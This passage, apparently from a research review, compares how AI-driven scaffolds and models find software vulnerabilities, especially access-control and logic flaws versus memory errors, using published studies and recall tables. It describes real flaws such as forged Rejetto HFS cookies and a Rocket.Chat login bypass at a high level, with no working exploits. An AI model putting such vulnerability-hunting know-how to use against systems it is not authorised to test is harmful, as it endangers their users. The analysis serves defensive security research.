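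Almost all the findings needed no human input after the initial prompt, although people had chosen the projects and designed the simple scaffold. The researchers put each project in an isolated container and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt, essentially a request to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and files that handle authentication could get a 5. Separate agents then started from different files, beginning with the highest rated. A final agent filtered out reports that were technically valid but unimportant.

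Most of the published examples were memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues gave four reasons. Critical software is often written in C and C++, which allow such errors. The easy bugs in that software are mostly gone, so finding the remaining ones is a good test. The team had long experience with memory corruption, and memory errors are easy to verify. All 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported in Firefox were real. The researchers acknowledged that they cannot verify logic bugs with the same near-perfect reliability. None of the four reasons is evidence that the model is better at finding memory errors.

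### A locked phone and a file server

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes five attack chains found with an unreleased research model. One of them bypassed the Android lock screen. Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026) reports that Claude extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 in controlled tests.

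The attack broke the rule that a locked phone must not give its files to someone who can't unlock it. That rule applies to every phone with a lock screen, so a model can infer it without special knowledge of one product. The outcome doesn't show what kind of flaw was responsible, because a memory error in the code behind the lock screen could have the same effect. In the summary, Ticong credits Claude with building the chains and doesn't mention human direction, but that isn't enough to conclude that the model worked alone.

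Rejetto HFS, a program for sharing files over the web, issues a signed cookie when a user logs in. The signature is supposed to prove that the server created the cookie. VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS < 3.2.1 Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key* describes CVE-2026-61500, a flaw that let an outsider work out the signing key and forge an administrator's cookie because the program derived the key from a random number generator that is not safe for cryptography.

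This is an authentication flaw, but it is closer to a pattern-rich flaw than its effect suggests. Signing keys must be unpredictable in every program, and VulnCheck files the flaw under CWE-338, the category for weak random number generators. A static analyser could look for such a generator near the code that creates a key. Showing that the weakness was exploitable took more work, because someone had to notice that the server also revealed output from the same generator.

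VulnCheck credits Zach Hanley of the security company Horizon3 "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", but doesn't describe who did what. Horizon3 had earlier quoted Hanley as saying the company had found impactful vulnerabilities within a few days of getting access to Mythos. The case is therefore good evidence that a researcher and a model can find such a flaw together, but it doesn't show whether the model would have found it without him.

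### GitHub's scans of 40 repositories

GitHub Security Lab, the company's vulnerability research team, scanned about 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes its open-source scaffold, which divides the work into stages and stores the results in a database.

The model first divides a repository into components and records each one's purpose, where it accepts outside input, and what an ordinary user can do with it. Next, it suggests kinds of vulnerability that each component might have, but GitHub tells it not to check them yet. A fresh session then checks each suggestion against the code. The instructions require file names, line numbers and a realistic attack, and state that finding nothing is acceptable.

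For authorization, the record of intended use is probably the most important part, because it requires the model to write down an approximate policy before looking for violations. The policy can be wrong, but the model does not have to infer it again from a single handler during the audit.

The researchers used versions of GPT-5 for the audits. The model made 1,003 suggestions and accepted 139 of them as vulnerabilities. These are the results for the main classes:

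| Class | Suggested | Accepted by the model | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDOR and other access control | 241 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Authentication | 91 | 15 | 16.5% |
| Business logic | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 131 | 17 | 13.0% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 110 | 17 | 15.5% |
| Path traversal | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
| SSRF | 45 | 7 | 15.6% |
| Command injection | 39 | 5 | 12.8% |
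| SQL injection | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Memory safety | 3 | 0 | 0% |

(In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a visitor's browser send a request that the visitor didn't intend.)

GitHub concluded that language models are particularly good at finding logic bugs, citing the 25% rate for business logic and the large number of access-control flaws. Neither figure supports this very well. The business-logic rate comes from only 24 suggestions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. Access control produced the most accepted reports mainly because the model suggested it most often. It made up 24% of the suggestions and 27% of the accepted reports, and was accepted at about the same rate as path traversal or SSRF.

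GitHub also sorts most of the classes into logical and technical issues. The model accepted 72 of 439 logical suggestions (16.4%) and 60 of 501 technical ones (12.0%). Chance could explain a difference this small, particularly since GitHub scanned most repositories more than once and the totals include duplicates.

The acceptance rate is the share of the model's own guesses that it later accepted. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a higher rate could mean better guesses or a more lenient audit. People checked only the 91 reports that remained after they removed duplicates. They rejected 20 as false positives (22%), set aside 52 as having too little impact (57%) and kept 19 as serious enough to report (21%). GitHub doesn't give these figures by vulnerability class, so the confirmation rate for access-control reports is unknown.

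About 78% of the 91 reports were therefore real in some sense, which is a good rate for a scan that includes flaws no automatic test can confirm. GitHub found that even the false positives had sound evidence in the code. Some were wrong because browsers or other systems outside the code provided protection, and others because the model missed one of several layers of authentication. Claude Code's false alarms in Semgrep's 2025 study often had the same cause.

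### Which of these rules belonged to one program?

The individual findings are more informative about logic flaws than the acceptance rates are. In Outline, a document-sharing application, a user needs permission to manage users before adding another person to a document. The routes for adding a group required only permission to edit, so an editor could give administrator rights to a group they belonged to. To recognise the flaw, the model had to compare the two kinds of route and understand Outline's permission levels. The scaffold found it on the first run, and the researchers confirmed it on a test installation.

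The model also correctly judged that a different inconsistency in access rules was harmless. A user with only read access could duplicate a document into a collection where they had the right to create documents. The model reasoned that this gave the user nothing beyond what they could get by copying and pasting the text. A tool that only compares permission checks would have reported the inconsistency.

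The flaw in the chat application Rocket.Chat was more dramatic but depended less on the application's policy. One version of the login code started checking the password but didn't wait for the result. In JavaScript, an unfinished check of this kind counts as true, so the code accepted any password for any user who had one set. The model traced the mistake through several files, and people then confirmed it on a test installation they built.

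| Flaw | Rule that the software broke | Where the rule applies | Human part in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botan | Trust only the exact certificate in the store | Any program that checks certificates | Probably none after the first prompt |
| Android | A locked phone withholds its files | Any phone with a lock screen | Unclear |
| Rejetto HFS | Outsiders can't predict the signing key | Any program that signs cookies | Joint credit with a researcher |
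| Rocket.Chat | Logging in requires the right password | Any application with passwords | People built the scaffold and confirmed the result |
| Outline | Only those who manage users may add groups | Outline | People built the scaffold and confirmed the result |
| WooCommerce | Shoppers can't read guests' orders | Most online shops | People built the scaffold and confirmed the result |

WooCommerce, which runs online shops, let any signed-in shopper see the names, addresses and phone numbers on guest orders. The rule against this is specific to shops, but probably no shop would want to allow it. Outline is the clearest case in the table of a model inferring a policy that could reasonably have been different. The authentication flaws would not have caused a crash, but they broke rules that a model could have learned from other software.

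### Okta's four pipelines

Okta, which sells identity and login services, scanned its own code with GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview. In September, Guillardoy and Nickels reported in *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* that different sequences of steps tended to find different types of vulnerability.

Okta built four scanning pipelines and ran them with both models on hundreds of repositories. One ran eight steps in sequence and could go back up to three times to search areas it had missed. Another, Sink-Thorough, ran two scanners in parallel, analyzed their findings in a series of steps, and split the results among four parallel checking steps. Every step ran as a separate Codex or Claude Code session, and Okta controlled which files passed from one step to the next.

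If the name Sink-Thorough reflects the method, that pipeline should be better at finding injection flaws than authorization flaws, because the only sink in a route that lacks an ownership check may be an ordinary database lookup. But Guillardoy and Nickels published no counts by pipeline or vulnerability class, so the size of the effect is unknown, and it might have differed between the two models.

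Okta got its best results when experts directed the agents. An expert might know which areas contained complicated authentication flows, or recognise that a report was wrong as written but close to a real flaw. The researchers also saved every session, so an expert could return to an interesting moment and continue from there. These results support the view that choosing where to look is a large part of the problem. They also mean that finding some of the vulnerabilities attributed to frontier models depended on a person who already knew the code.

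People had to correct the severity ratings as well. The models often treated a service as exposed to the internet when Okta had configured it otherwise. Such deployment details can also determine whether an authorization flaw exists, and they may not be in the repository.

### What a list of discoveries leaves out

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. On November 2, it listed 95 public CVE records with their classes:

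| Class | Records |
|---|---|
| Memory accessed out of bounds or after its release | 65 |
| Injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and SSRF | 9 |
| Certificates, signatures or other proofs of authenticity not properly checked | 7 |
| Authentication bypass or broken authorization | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

The list has about 13 times as many memory records as authentication and authorization records. Four of the memory findings have two records each, but this barely changes the ratio. Nobody knows how many flaws of each class the models missed, so the list can't show whether Claude is much better at finding memory errors.

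The number of listed flaws in a class depends on four quantities:

listed flaws = flaws in the searched code × recall × share confirmed × share made public

Only recall measures how well the model finds a given class of flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that the searched code contains 4 times as many memory flaws as authorization flaws, that a memory flaw the model finds is 1.5 times as likely to be confirmed, and that a confirmed one is twice as likely to be public by now. The list would then contain 12 memory flaws for every authorization flaw, even if recall were the same for both classes.

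The choice of software clearly has a large effect on which flaws are found. Of the 95 records, 15 concern programs written mainly in languages that manage memory automatically, such as PHP, Go and JavaScript. None of those 15 is a memory error, and 4 are authentication or authorization flaws, compared with only 1 of the other 80. GitHub searched mostly web applications and got nearly the opposite mix from Anthropic's overall list. Of its model's 139 accepted reports, 53 concern access control or authentication and none concern memory. After finding the WooCommerce flaw, GitHub also added more online shops to its targets, which made it more likely to find similar flaws.

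Memory errors are easier to confirm because a crash can be enough to prove one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis as a candidate. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed. The reviewed reports aren't a random sample, because Anthropic gave priority to serious findings. The confirmation rate also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by vulnerability class.

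In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called Anthropic's April examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. Later figures only partly answer that question. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that by late summer Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). Some of the withdrawn findings were probably not false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit gives it a new hash. Garrity's severity comparison is harder to dismiss. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

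### Are the logic flaws still hidden?

The public list may understate logic flaws, because they may take longer to fix than memory errors. An out-of-bounds write may need only one more length check. To repair an authorization flaw, maintainers may have to agree on who should have access and then change every route that enforces it. Memory errors would then become public first, starting with the simplest.

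Anthropic's disclosure policy makes this plausible. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a lagging indicator of what its models can do, because it normally waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before disclosing a flaw. The dashboard shows a flaw's class only after this period ends. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported. GitHub's programme, which finds many authorization flaws, also had a backlog. When it published its results, about 20 of the more than 80 vulnerabilities it had reported had been disclosed.

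But logic flaws can be fixed quickly, as when Outline's developers repaired theirs within three days. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal the reports behind their hashes within 135 days of telling the maintainers. For flaws reported by April 7, that period ended in August, so delay is a poor explanation for their absence from a November list, though it remains a good one for more recent reports. Some of the April finds may have appeared by then, since the dashboard includes an authentication bypass in Rocket.Chat that gave administrator rights, much like one of the types described in April.

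Each hash in the ledger covers a document that includes the flaw's class, so once the disclosure periods have passed, a researcher could compare the classes of all the findings from one month. This would remove most of the bias from slow fixes, but it would still not reveal the flaws that the models missed. The new logic bugs from Anthropic's December study will have the same limitation.

### Older models pointed at the right file

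Vidoc Security, which sells a product for finding vulnerabilities, argued that much of what Anthropic had presented as new was already possible with public models. It gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the files containing five of the patched flaws and ran each model three times per flaw in an open-source coding agent. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

| Flaw | Kind | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
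|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Memory overflow in authentication code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Missing range check that leads to a crash | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Out-of-bounds write in video decoding | Partial | Partial |
| Botan | Certificate wrongly trusted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| wolfSSL | Certificate signature not properly checked | Partial | Partial |

The results don't follow a consistent pattern by vulnerability class. Each model found the Botan logic flaw every time and missed the FFmpeg memory error. Schneier and Lie mention that the company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller and cheaper models. So models could recognise some of these flaws before Mythos Preview.

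wolfSSL, a cryptography library, never checked whether the type of hash used in a signature was suitable for the type of key. A hash is a short value computed from the data that the signature covers. The best attempt by a model found the right place in the code, but it noticed only that the hash's length was not checked, which would have led a developer to add the wrong check. Tests on labelled functions had also produced many explanations that pointed to the right code but misunderstood the flaw.

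For each project, Vidoc started from a file that it knew to be vulnerable, and the prompt for Botan named a second file that could confirm the flaw. Giving the models the right file is a smaller advantage than it seems, because Anthropic's scaffold also assigned each agent a file, and Vidoc's models divided the files into sections themselves. But Anthropic's agents had to work through many files with nothing important to find. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000, although the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50.

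Vidoc didn't report how often its models raised false alarms, either in these files or in safe ones. A model that flags a missing check in every file would also find Botan's flaw three times out of three. An automatic checker could discard most false alarms about memory errors, but not those about certificate trust or access control. Vidoc also didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's exploits, and it couldn't test the web logic flaws because their details were still secret. None of the five flaws depended on an application's access policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mythos Preview is better at inferring one.

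## July to October 2026: the same models with and without a guided search

Vidoc gave its models the files that contained the flaws but didn't test the same models without that help. Two academic studies from 2026 made this comparison on access-control flaws that people had already confirmed. In July, Armillotta and colleagues tested a scaffold called Antaeus on C and C++ programs. In October, Duarte and colleagues tested one called ABSENTIA on web applications. Both groups ran the same model with and without the scaffold, then kept the scaffold and changed the model. Duarte and colleagues also tested ABSENTIA on injection flaws, which allows a comparison of one model upgrade's effect on both classes.

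### Five stages and a missing check

Antaeus is easiest to follow on the libvirt flaw from 2020, where a missing check lets read-only clients change a timeout. This is a shortened version of the function:

```c
int virDomainAgentSetResponseTimeout(virDomainPtr domain, int timeout)
{
    virConnectPtr conn = domain->conn;
    /* comparable functions call virCheckReadOnlyGoto() here */
    return conn->driver->domainAgentSetResponseTimeout(domain, timeout);
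}
```

Antaeus starts by choosing which functions to read. libvirt has 9,890 source files, and keyword filters cut these to 477 files with 12,882 functions that might matter for access control. Antaeus shortens each function to its signature (its name, inputs and output) and the names of the functions it calls, so that a model can survey and rank thousands of them. Antaeus kept 250 for detailed reading, including the flawed one.

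It then gathers local context for each function, such as the code of the functions it calls directly and the definitions of its types and constants. To this it adds a summary of the whole repository, which an agent writes once. The summary covers what the software is for, who can call it, what it protects, what information it releases, and where trusted and untrusted parts meet. A model could learn from the summary that some libvirt clients connect with read-only rights.

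In the third stage, the model fills in a fixed form. It lists the function's sinks (here, operations that change a protected resource or release information) and the conditions that make each one safe. It marks each condition as satisfied or not and cites the code. In the libvirt function, the sink is the call that changes the timeout. The condition is that the client has permission to make changes, and no line of code enforces it.

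Models working this way raise many groundless concerns, often the same one about dozens of similar functions. The fourth stage therefore compares each unmet condition with the conditions at similar sinks in the same repository:

coverage = similar sinks with the same unmet condition ÷ all similar sinks

Antaeus discards the finding if there are enough similar sinks and the coverage is high, because a check missing everywhere is probably not required. libvirt's comparable functions do reject read-only clients, so the coverage is low and Antaeus keeps the finding. The last stage reports the remaining findings with their evidence.

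If the developers of the invoice application had forgotten the ownership check on every route, this comparison might lead Antaeus to discard all the findings as normal for that project. In the tests, however, the comparison removed about a quarter of the false reports without losing any of the known flaws.

### Twenty flaws instead of five

Armillotta and colleagues used 35 repositories, each with a confirmed flaw labelled as improper access control (CWE-284) or exposure of information (CWE-200). They ran each setup three times. They counted a detection only if the report identified the right operation and explained the flaw correctly, and they judged this themselves. The averages per run in the table below come from the published results for each flaw.

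| Model and setup | Flaws found in any of three runs | Average flaws per run | False reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, unaided agent | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7, agent with Antaeus's ranking | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.7, one function at a time | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7 in Antaeus | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
| Opus 4.8, unaided agent | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Opus 4.8, agent with Antaeus's ranking | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |
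| Opus 4.8 in Antaeus | 20 | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, with or without the ranking | 0 | 0 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4, one function at a time | 8 | 6.3 | 5,516 |
| GPT-5.4 in Antaeus | 14 | 12.7 | 3,606 |

With Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 16 flaws that the unaided agent missed, while the agent found only one that Antaeus missed. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

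The older Opus 4.7 with Antaeus also found far more than the newer Opus 4.8 without it, and upgrading from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 inside Antaeus left the total at 20. The strong form of the evidence-selection hypothesis predicts both results. But the model still matters, since GPT-5.4 found six fewer flaws than either Opus model in the same scaffold. In Semgrep's scaffold, moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol had doubled recall.

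The zero for Codex is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can't recognise these flaws. The same model found eight when it received functions one at a time with no context, so the problem was probably how the agent searched or which flaws it reported.

A ranked list of functions alone raised Opus 4.7's total from 5 to 13 but barely helped Opus 4.8, whose average per run fell slightly. Armillotta and colleagues explain that the agents still read only part of the list. Antaeus shows the model every function on the list instead of letting it choose which to read.

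All this reading produces many false reports. Opus 4.7 in Antaeus made about 50 per repository in each run, which would take a reviewer a day to check at ten minutes each. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted every report that didn't match the known flaw as false. Still, a team with little time for review might reasonably prefer the unaided Opus 4.8, which made about 60 false reports for each flaw it found in a run, compared with about 100 for Antaeus.

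That also makes the comparison of recall a little unfair to the agents. Seven runs of the unaided Opus 4.8 would produce about as many false reports as one run of Antaeus. Opus 4.8 found four of its seven flaws in only one run out of three, so more runs would probably find others. But it would have to find many more to match the 17 flaws that Antaeus found in an average run.

### The code and the rule

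Armillotta and colleagues also ran Antaeus without the local code and, separately, without the repository summary. The table also includes their single-function test, which used neither and may have differed from Antaeus in other ways.

| Context | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 9 | 8 |
| Function and local code | 11 | 8 |
| Function and repository summary | 13 | 9 |
| Function, local code and summary | 20 | 14 |

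Either kind of context helps only slightly by itself, but together they help Opus 4.7 find 11 more flaws and GPT-5.4 find 6 more. This makes sense for flaws that depend on a program's own rules. The summary may show that read-only clients exist, but without the surrounding code a model can't check whether another function rejects them. A model with only the code can trace every call and still have no information that any client should be rejected.

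The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers don't say how often they repeated these tests. If they ran each test once, the fair comparison for Opus 4.7 is with the average of about 17 flaws per run, so the drop to 13 or 11 is smaller than it looks.

Opus 4.7 found the libvirt flaw in all three runs of Antaeus but missed it without the repository summary, as the researchers expected. However, GPT-5.4 also found it in all three runs when given only the function, which contains nothing about read-only clients. It may have learned libvirt's conventions in training, or learned about this flaw, which has been public since 2020.

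### Could the models have remembered the answers?

Of the 35 flaws, 28 came from an existing collection of public vulnerabilities, the newest of which dates from 2023. The other seven became public after March 2026, later than the training cutoff of every model in the study.

| Setup | 28 older flaws | 7 newer flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Antaeus | 16 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 in Antaeus | 12 (43%) | 2 (29%) |
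| Opus 4.7, unaided agent | 4 (14%) | 1 (14%) |
| Opus 4.8, unaided agent | 6 (21%) | 1 (14%) |
| Opus 4.7, agent with the ranking | 9 (32%) | 4 (57%) |

Opus 4.7 did equally well on old and new flaws, with or without Antaeus, so its results show no sign of memorisation, but seven flaws are too few to rule it out. On the newer flaws, Antaeus did no better than an agent given the same ranking.

Memorization can greatly raise success rates on flaws of this kind. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 132 real business-logic flaws, with names, version numbers and other clues to the original software removed. The agents had to exploit the flaws in running copies of the applications, in some cases with access to the source code. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate, at 23% of attempts. On 20 flaws tested both ways, restoring the software's identity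 raised the success rate across systems from 21% to 41%.

Scores on public flaws in well-known projects are therefore likely to be too high. The comparison between Antaeus and the unaided agents is more reliable, since an unaided agent exploring libvirt can also identify the project. Memorization would distort that comparison only if a scaffold led the model to recall more of its training data.

### An auditor for every route

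ABSENTIA does for web applications roughly what Antaeus does for C programs, but it reads every route it can find, without ranking them. The applications in its tests had a median of 220 routes, and one had 999.

ABSENTIA, by Duarte and colleagues, begins with an agent that works out which framework, database and login system the application uses, and whether it decides who may see which records by ownership, role or both. Two more agents then write search patterns for that application. Indico's developers, for example, declare routes with `_bp.add_url_rule`, which a pattern written for another application could miss. ABSENTIA runs the patterns over the code and stores the matches as a graph that links each route to the function that handles it, the input it reads, the checks that run before it and the database queries it leads to.

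A separate agent then audits each route through what Duarte and colleagues call invariant falsification. It states the properties that the route should guarantee, finds the code that is supposed to enforce each one, and tries to describe a request that the application would accept but the property forbids. If it can't describe one, it reports nothing. For the invoice route, a finding might look like this:

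| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Invariant | Only the account that owns an invoice may read it |
| Enforcing code | None; the query selects by number alone |
| Falsifying request | A customer who owns invoice 1041 requests 1042 |
| Precondition | The customer has logged in |
| Effect | The customer receives a stranger's invoice |

As with Anthropic's property tests, a wrongly guessed invariant would produce a finding as convincing as one from a correct invariant. The only protection is what the agents have learned about the application's policy, which they also have to infer from the code.

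### From 3 flaws to 18

To test ABSENTIA, Duarte and colleagues built BAC-BENCH, a set of 30 published authorization flaws from 25 open-source projects, with the repaired version of each. Half are IDORs and ten are missing authorization. All became public in July 2025 or later, probably after the training cutoff of MiniMax-2.5, the open-weight model that runs ABSENTIA. (Confusingly, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, gave the name BAC-BENCH to a different set of 46 flaws, which tests whether models can repair a flaw from its description.)

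All three setups below used MiniMax-2.5. For precision, Claude Opus 4.8 checked a random sample of each setup's reports against the code.

| Setup | Known flaws found | Reports per flaw tested | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One route at a time, with falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the gain in recall came from making the model read every route. The unaided agent had up to 200 turns per repository but used 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs it ended the search as complete, and in the other six it filled its context window. Its reports were usually right. By rough arithmetic, it produced about four confirmed reports per repository, but the flaws it found were seldom the ones in the benchmark.

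As with Antaeus, the guided search did much more work than the unaided agent. A full ABSENTIA run cost a median of $44 and as much as $316. Duarte and colleagues didn't test whether the unaided agent would have matched the guided search if they had restarted it until its runs cost the same in total.

CodeQL and Semgrep's rule-based analyser found none of the 30. Semgrep made 6,398 reports on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 concerned the right file or route, and none described the flaw. CodeQL had the best overall score on a set of Java injection tests in the same study, so the gap between the two classes is very wide for conventional analysers.

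ABSENTIA also had to stop reporting each flaw once the developers had fixed it, and it did so for 17 of the 19 flaws it had found. GPT-4 did much worse on the PrimeVul pairs, usually flagging both the vulnerable and fixed versions or neither.

### What falsification added

Falsification raised the number of known flaws found from 18 to 19, which is well within the normal variation between runs. When Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on the eight smallest repositories, the result was the same every time for six flaws, but ABSENTIA found the other two in only some runs.

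The apparent benefit is in precision, which rose from 40.5% to 50.8%. To check this, one of the researchers reviewed 100 of Opus 4.8's decisions without knowing the model's verdicts or which setup had produced each report. Among the 73 reports that both the researcher and the model treated as claims about authorization, the results were:

| Reports confirmed by | Without falsification | With falsification |
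|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 50% |
| Human reviewer | 43% | 42% |

The reviewer agreed with Opus 4.8 on 85% of these reports but found no difference between the two setups. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't support their claiming the precision gain. With so few reports, a real improvement could easily have been missed.

Falsification cut the number of reports by a third without losing known flaws overall. That saves reviewers time, but if the reviewer's equal rates are right, the reports it removed were about as likely to be real as those it kept.

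### Reaching the code and judging it

A scaffold can miss a flaw because it never shows the model the right code, or because the model reads the code and misjudges it:

recall = share of flaws whose code the model reads × share of those it judges correctly

| Scaffold | Reached | Judged correctly once reached | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus with Opus 4.7 | 35 of 35 | 20 of 35 (57%) | 57% |
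| ABSENTIA with MiniMax-2.5 | 27 of 30 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 63% |

When a scaffold guides the search, most of the remaining misses are errors of judgement. In ABSENTIA, the graph left out three flawed routes, and the agents read eight others without reporting the flaws. Antaeus showed the model all 35 flawed functions, so all 15 of its misses happened at a later stage. Some of these may come from missing context, since Antaeus follows calls only one level deep.

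For the unaided agents, the evidence suggests that reaching the code is the larger problem. In November, *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools that all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and were told which endpoint to examine. The tests covered 69 endpoints with published access-control flaws, each in vulnerable and repaired form.

| Setup | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
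|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a fixed extract of the code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Codex, free to read the repository | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code, free to read the repository | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| FLINT, the researchers' own scaffold | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |

An agent that knows which endpoint to examine can therefore follow the code very well. It did better than the same model given a fixed extract, and better than FLINT, in which a conventional program verifies every protective check the model reports. Unaided agents did so badly on BAC-BENCH and in the Antaeus tests at least partly because nobody told them where to start. However, the models and flaws differed between these studies, and asking about one endpoint is a strong hint that something is wrong there.

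The agents' explanations were less reliable than their verdicts. On 41 flaws that Yang, Kang and colleagues had discovered, Claude Code flagged 34 of the endpoints but correctly identified the operation an attacker would abuse in only 21. Codex flagged 40 and correctly identified the operation in 23. FLINT flagged 33 and correctly identified the operation in 28, but it had an advantage because the researchers developed it on these flaws.

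*DREA* shows that better searching has a similar limit. Its two-agent scaffold raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 19–26% to 30–42% across three models. Yet with or without the scaffold, 26–55% of the correct "vulnerable" verdicts rested on a wrong explanation. Telling a model the rule might help more, which Anthropic's December study tests.

Which scaffold works best also depends on the model. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the published description of a flaw and asked them to locate it. On the 31 hardest cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash located seven flaws when run in the open-source agent OpenHands but only three when run in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 located two in OpenHands and four in Claude Code. These counts are small, but changing the model had a much larger effect in FLINT. With the bigger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FLINT told only 29.6% of pairs apart, less than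 half as many as with the smaller model. The researchers had written its prompts for the smaller model, so a poor result after a model upgrade may reflect a bad fit between the new model and the scaffold.

### One model upgrade, two classes of flaw

Duarte and colleagues also replaced MiniMax-2.5 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. On BAC-BENCH, Sonnet 5 read the same 27 flawed routes that MiniMax had located. When the researchers asked it to rebuild the graph for the applications with the three missing routes, it didn't locate any of those routes.

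The injection cases come from the Python version of the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small artificial test cases. It has 240 vulnerable and 437 safe cases in ten categories, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. The injection figures below are averages over the ten categories.

| Measure | MiniMax-2.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection flaws detected | 85% | 95% | +10 points |
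| Authorization flaws detected, of 27 located | 70% (19) | 81% (22) | +11 points |
| Gap in detection | 15 points | 14 points | −1 point |
| Safe injection cases wrongly flagged | 42% | 14% | −28 points |
| Safe authorization cases wrongly flagged | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a better model narrows the gap between injection and authorization flaws, and the gap in detection rates barely changed. If the three routes that neither model located count as misses, authorization detection rises from 63% to 73% with Sonnet 5, and the gap is 22 points for both models. Measured by misses, the gap widened, because Sonnet 5 cut missed injection flaws by two thirds but missed authorization flaws only from eight to five.

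Detection of injection flaws had little room to improve, however. Sonnet 5 found every flaw in nine of the ten categories and half of those in the tenth, code injection. On harder injection tests, the upgrade might have shown a bigger gain and a widening gap. There is a hint of this in SQL injection, the category closest to the invoice search route, where MiniMax found 60% of the flaws and Sonnet 5 found all of them. Neither model flagged any safe cases in that category.

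The fall in false alarms is the largest change in the table. In a codebase where one place in twenty is flawed, the injection figures imply that about 10% of MiniMax's reports would be right, compared with about 26% of Sonnet 5's. The upgrade therefore made the tool much more usable on injection, and somewhat more thorough.

Nobody knows whether authorization improved in the same way. Duarte and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-positive rate for BAC-BENCH because they had no list of safe routes. They could have measured how many of Sonnet 5's reports were correct, or how often it reported nothing on repaired code, but they give those figures only for MiniMax. A model that reads code better might reject many false alarms for both SQL injection and authorization by finding protective code elsewhere. It would still struggle with false alarms caused by a wrong guess about the authorization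 policy, which have no equivalent in SQL injection.

The authorization result is also fragile. Sonnet 5 found four flaws that MiniMax missed and missed one that MiniMax found. If the two models were equally good, five disagreements would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. Duarte and colleagues also reanalysed the 30 vulnerable versions with MiniMax for another experiment, reusing some earlier verdicts. This time MiniMax found four flaws it had previously missed and missed two it had previously found, so six verdicts changed without a change of model, compared with the five that differed between models.

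The two tests also differed. Sonnet 5 ran every stage of ABSENTIA on the injection cases but only the route-reading stage on BAC-BENCH. The injection cases are short and artificial, while the authorization flaws are in real applications with a median of 151,000 lines of code. Because Sonnet 5 is a newer model, its training data may also have included some of the published advisories. The upgrade made the injection run about six times as expensive.

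Newer models still do better on some classes than others, although the categories don't match these exactly. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven current models could find and repair flaws planted in real repositories without being told what was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall success rate, at 67%. The hardest classes were trust boundaries and request handling, with a best score of 58%, and authentication and sessions, with a best score of 60%. The best score for cryptography and secrets was almost 80%. These figures combine finding a flaw with fixing it, and they come from a single date, so they don't show whether the differences are shrinking.

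## December 2026: nine models on 21 historical logic bugs

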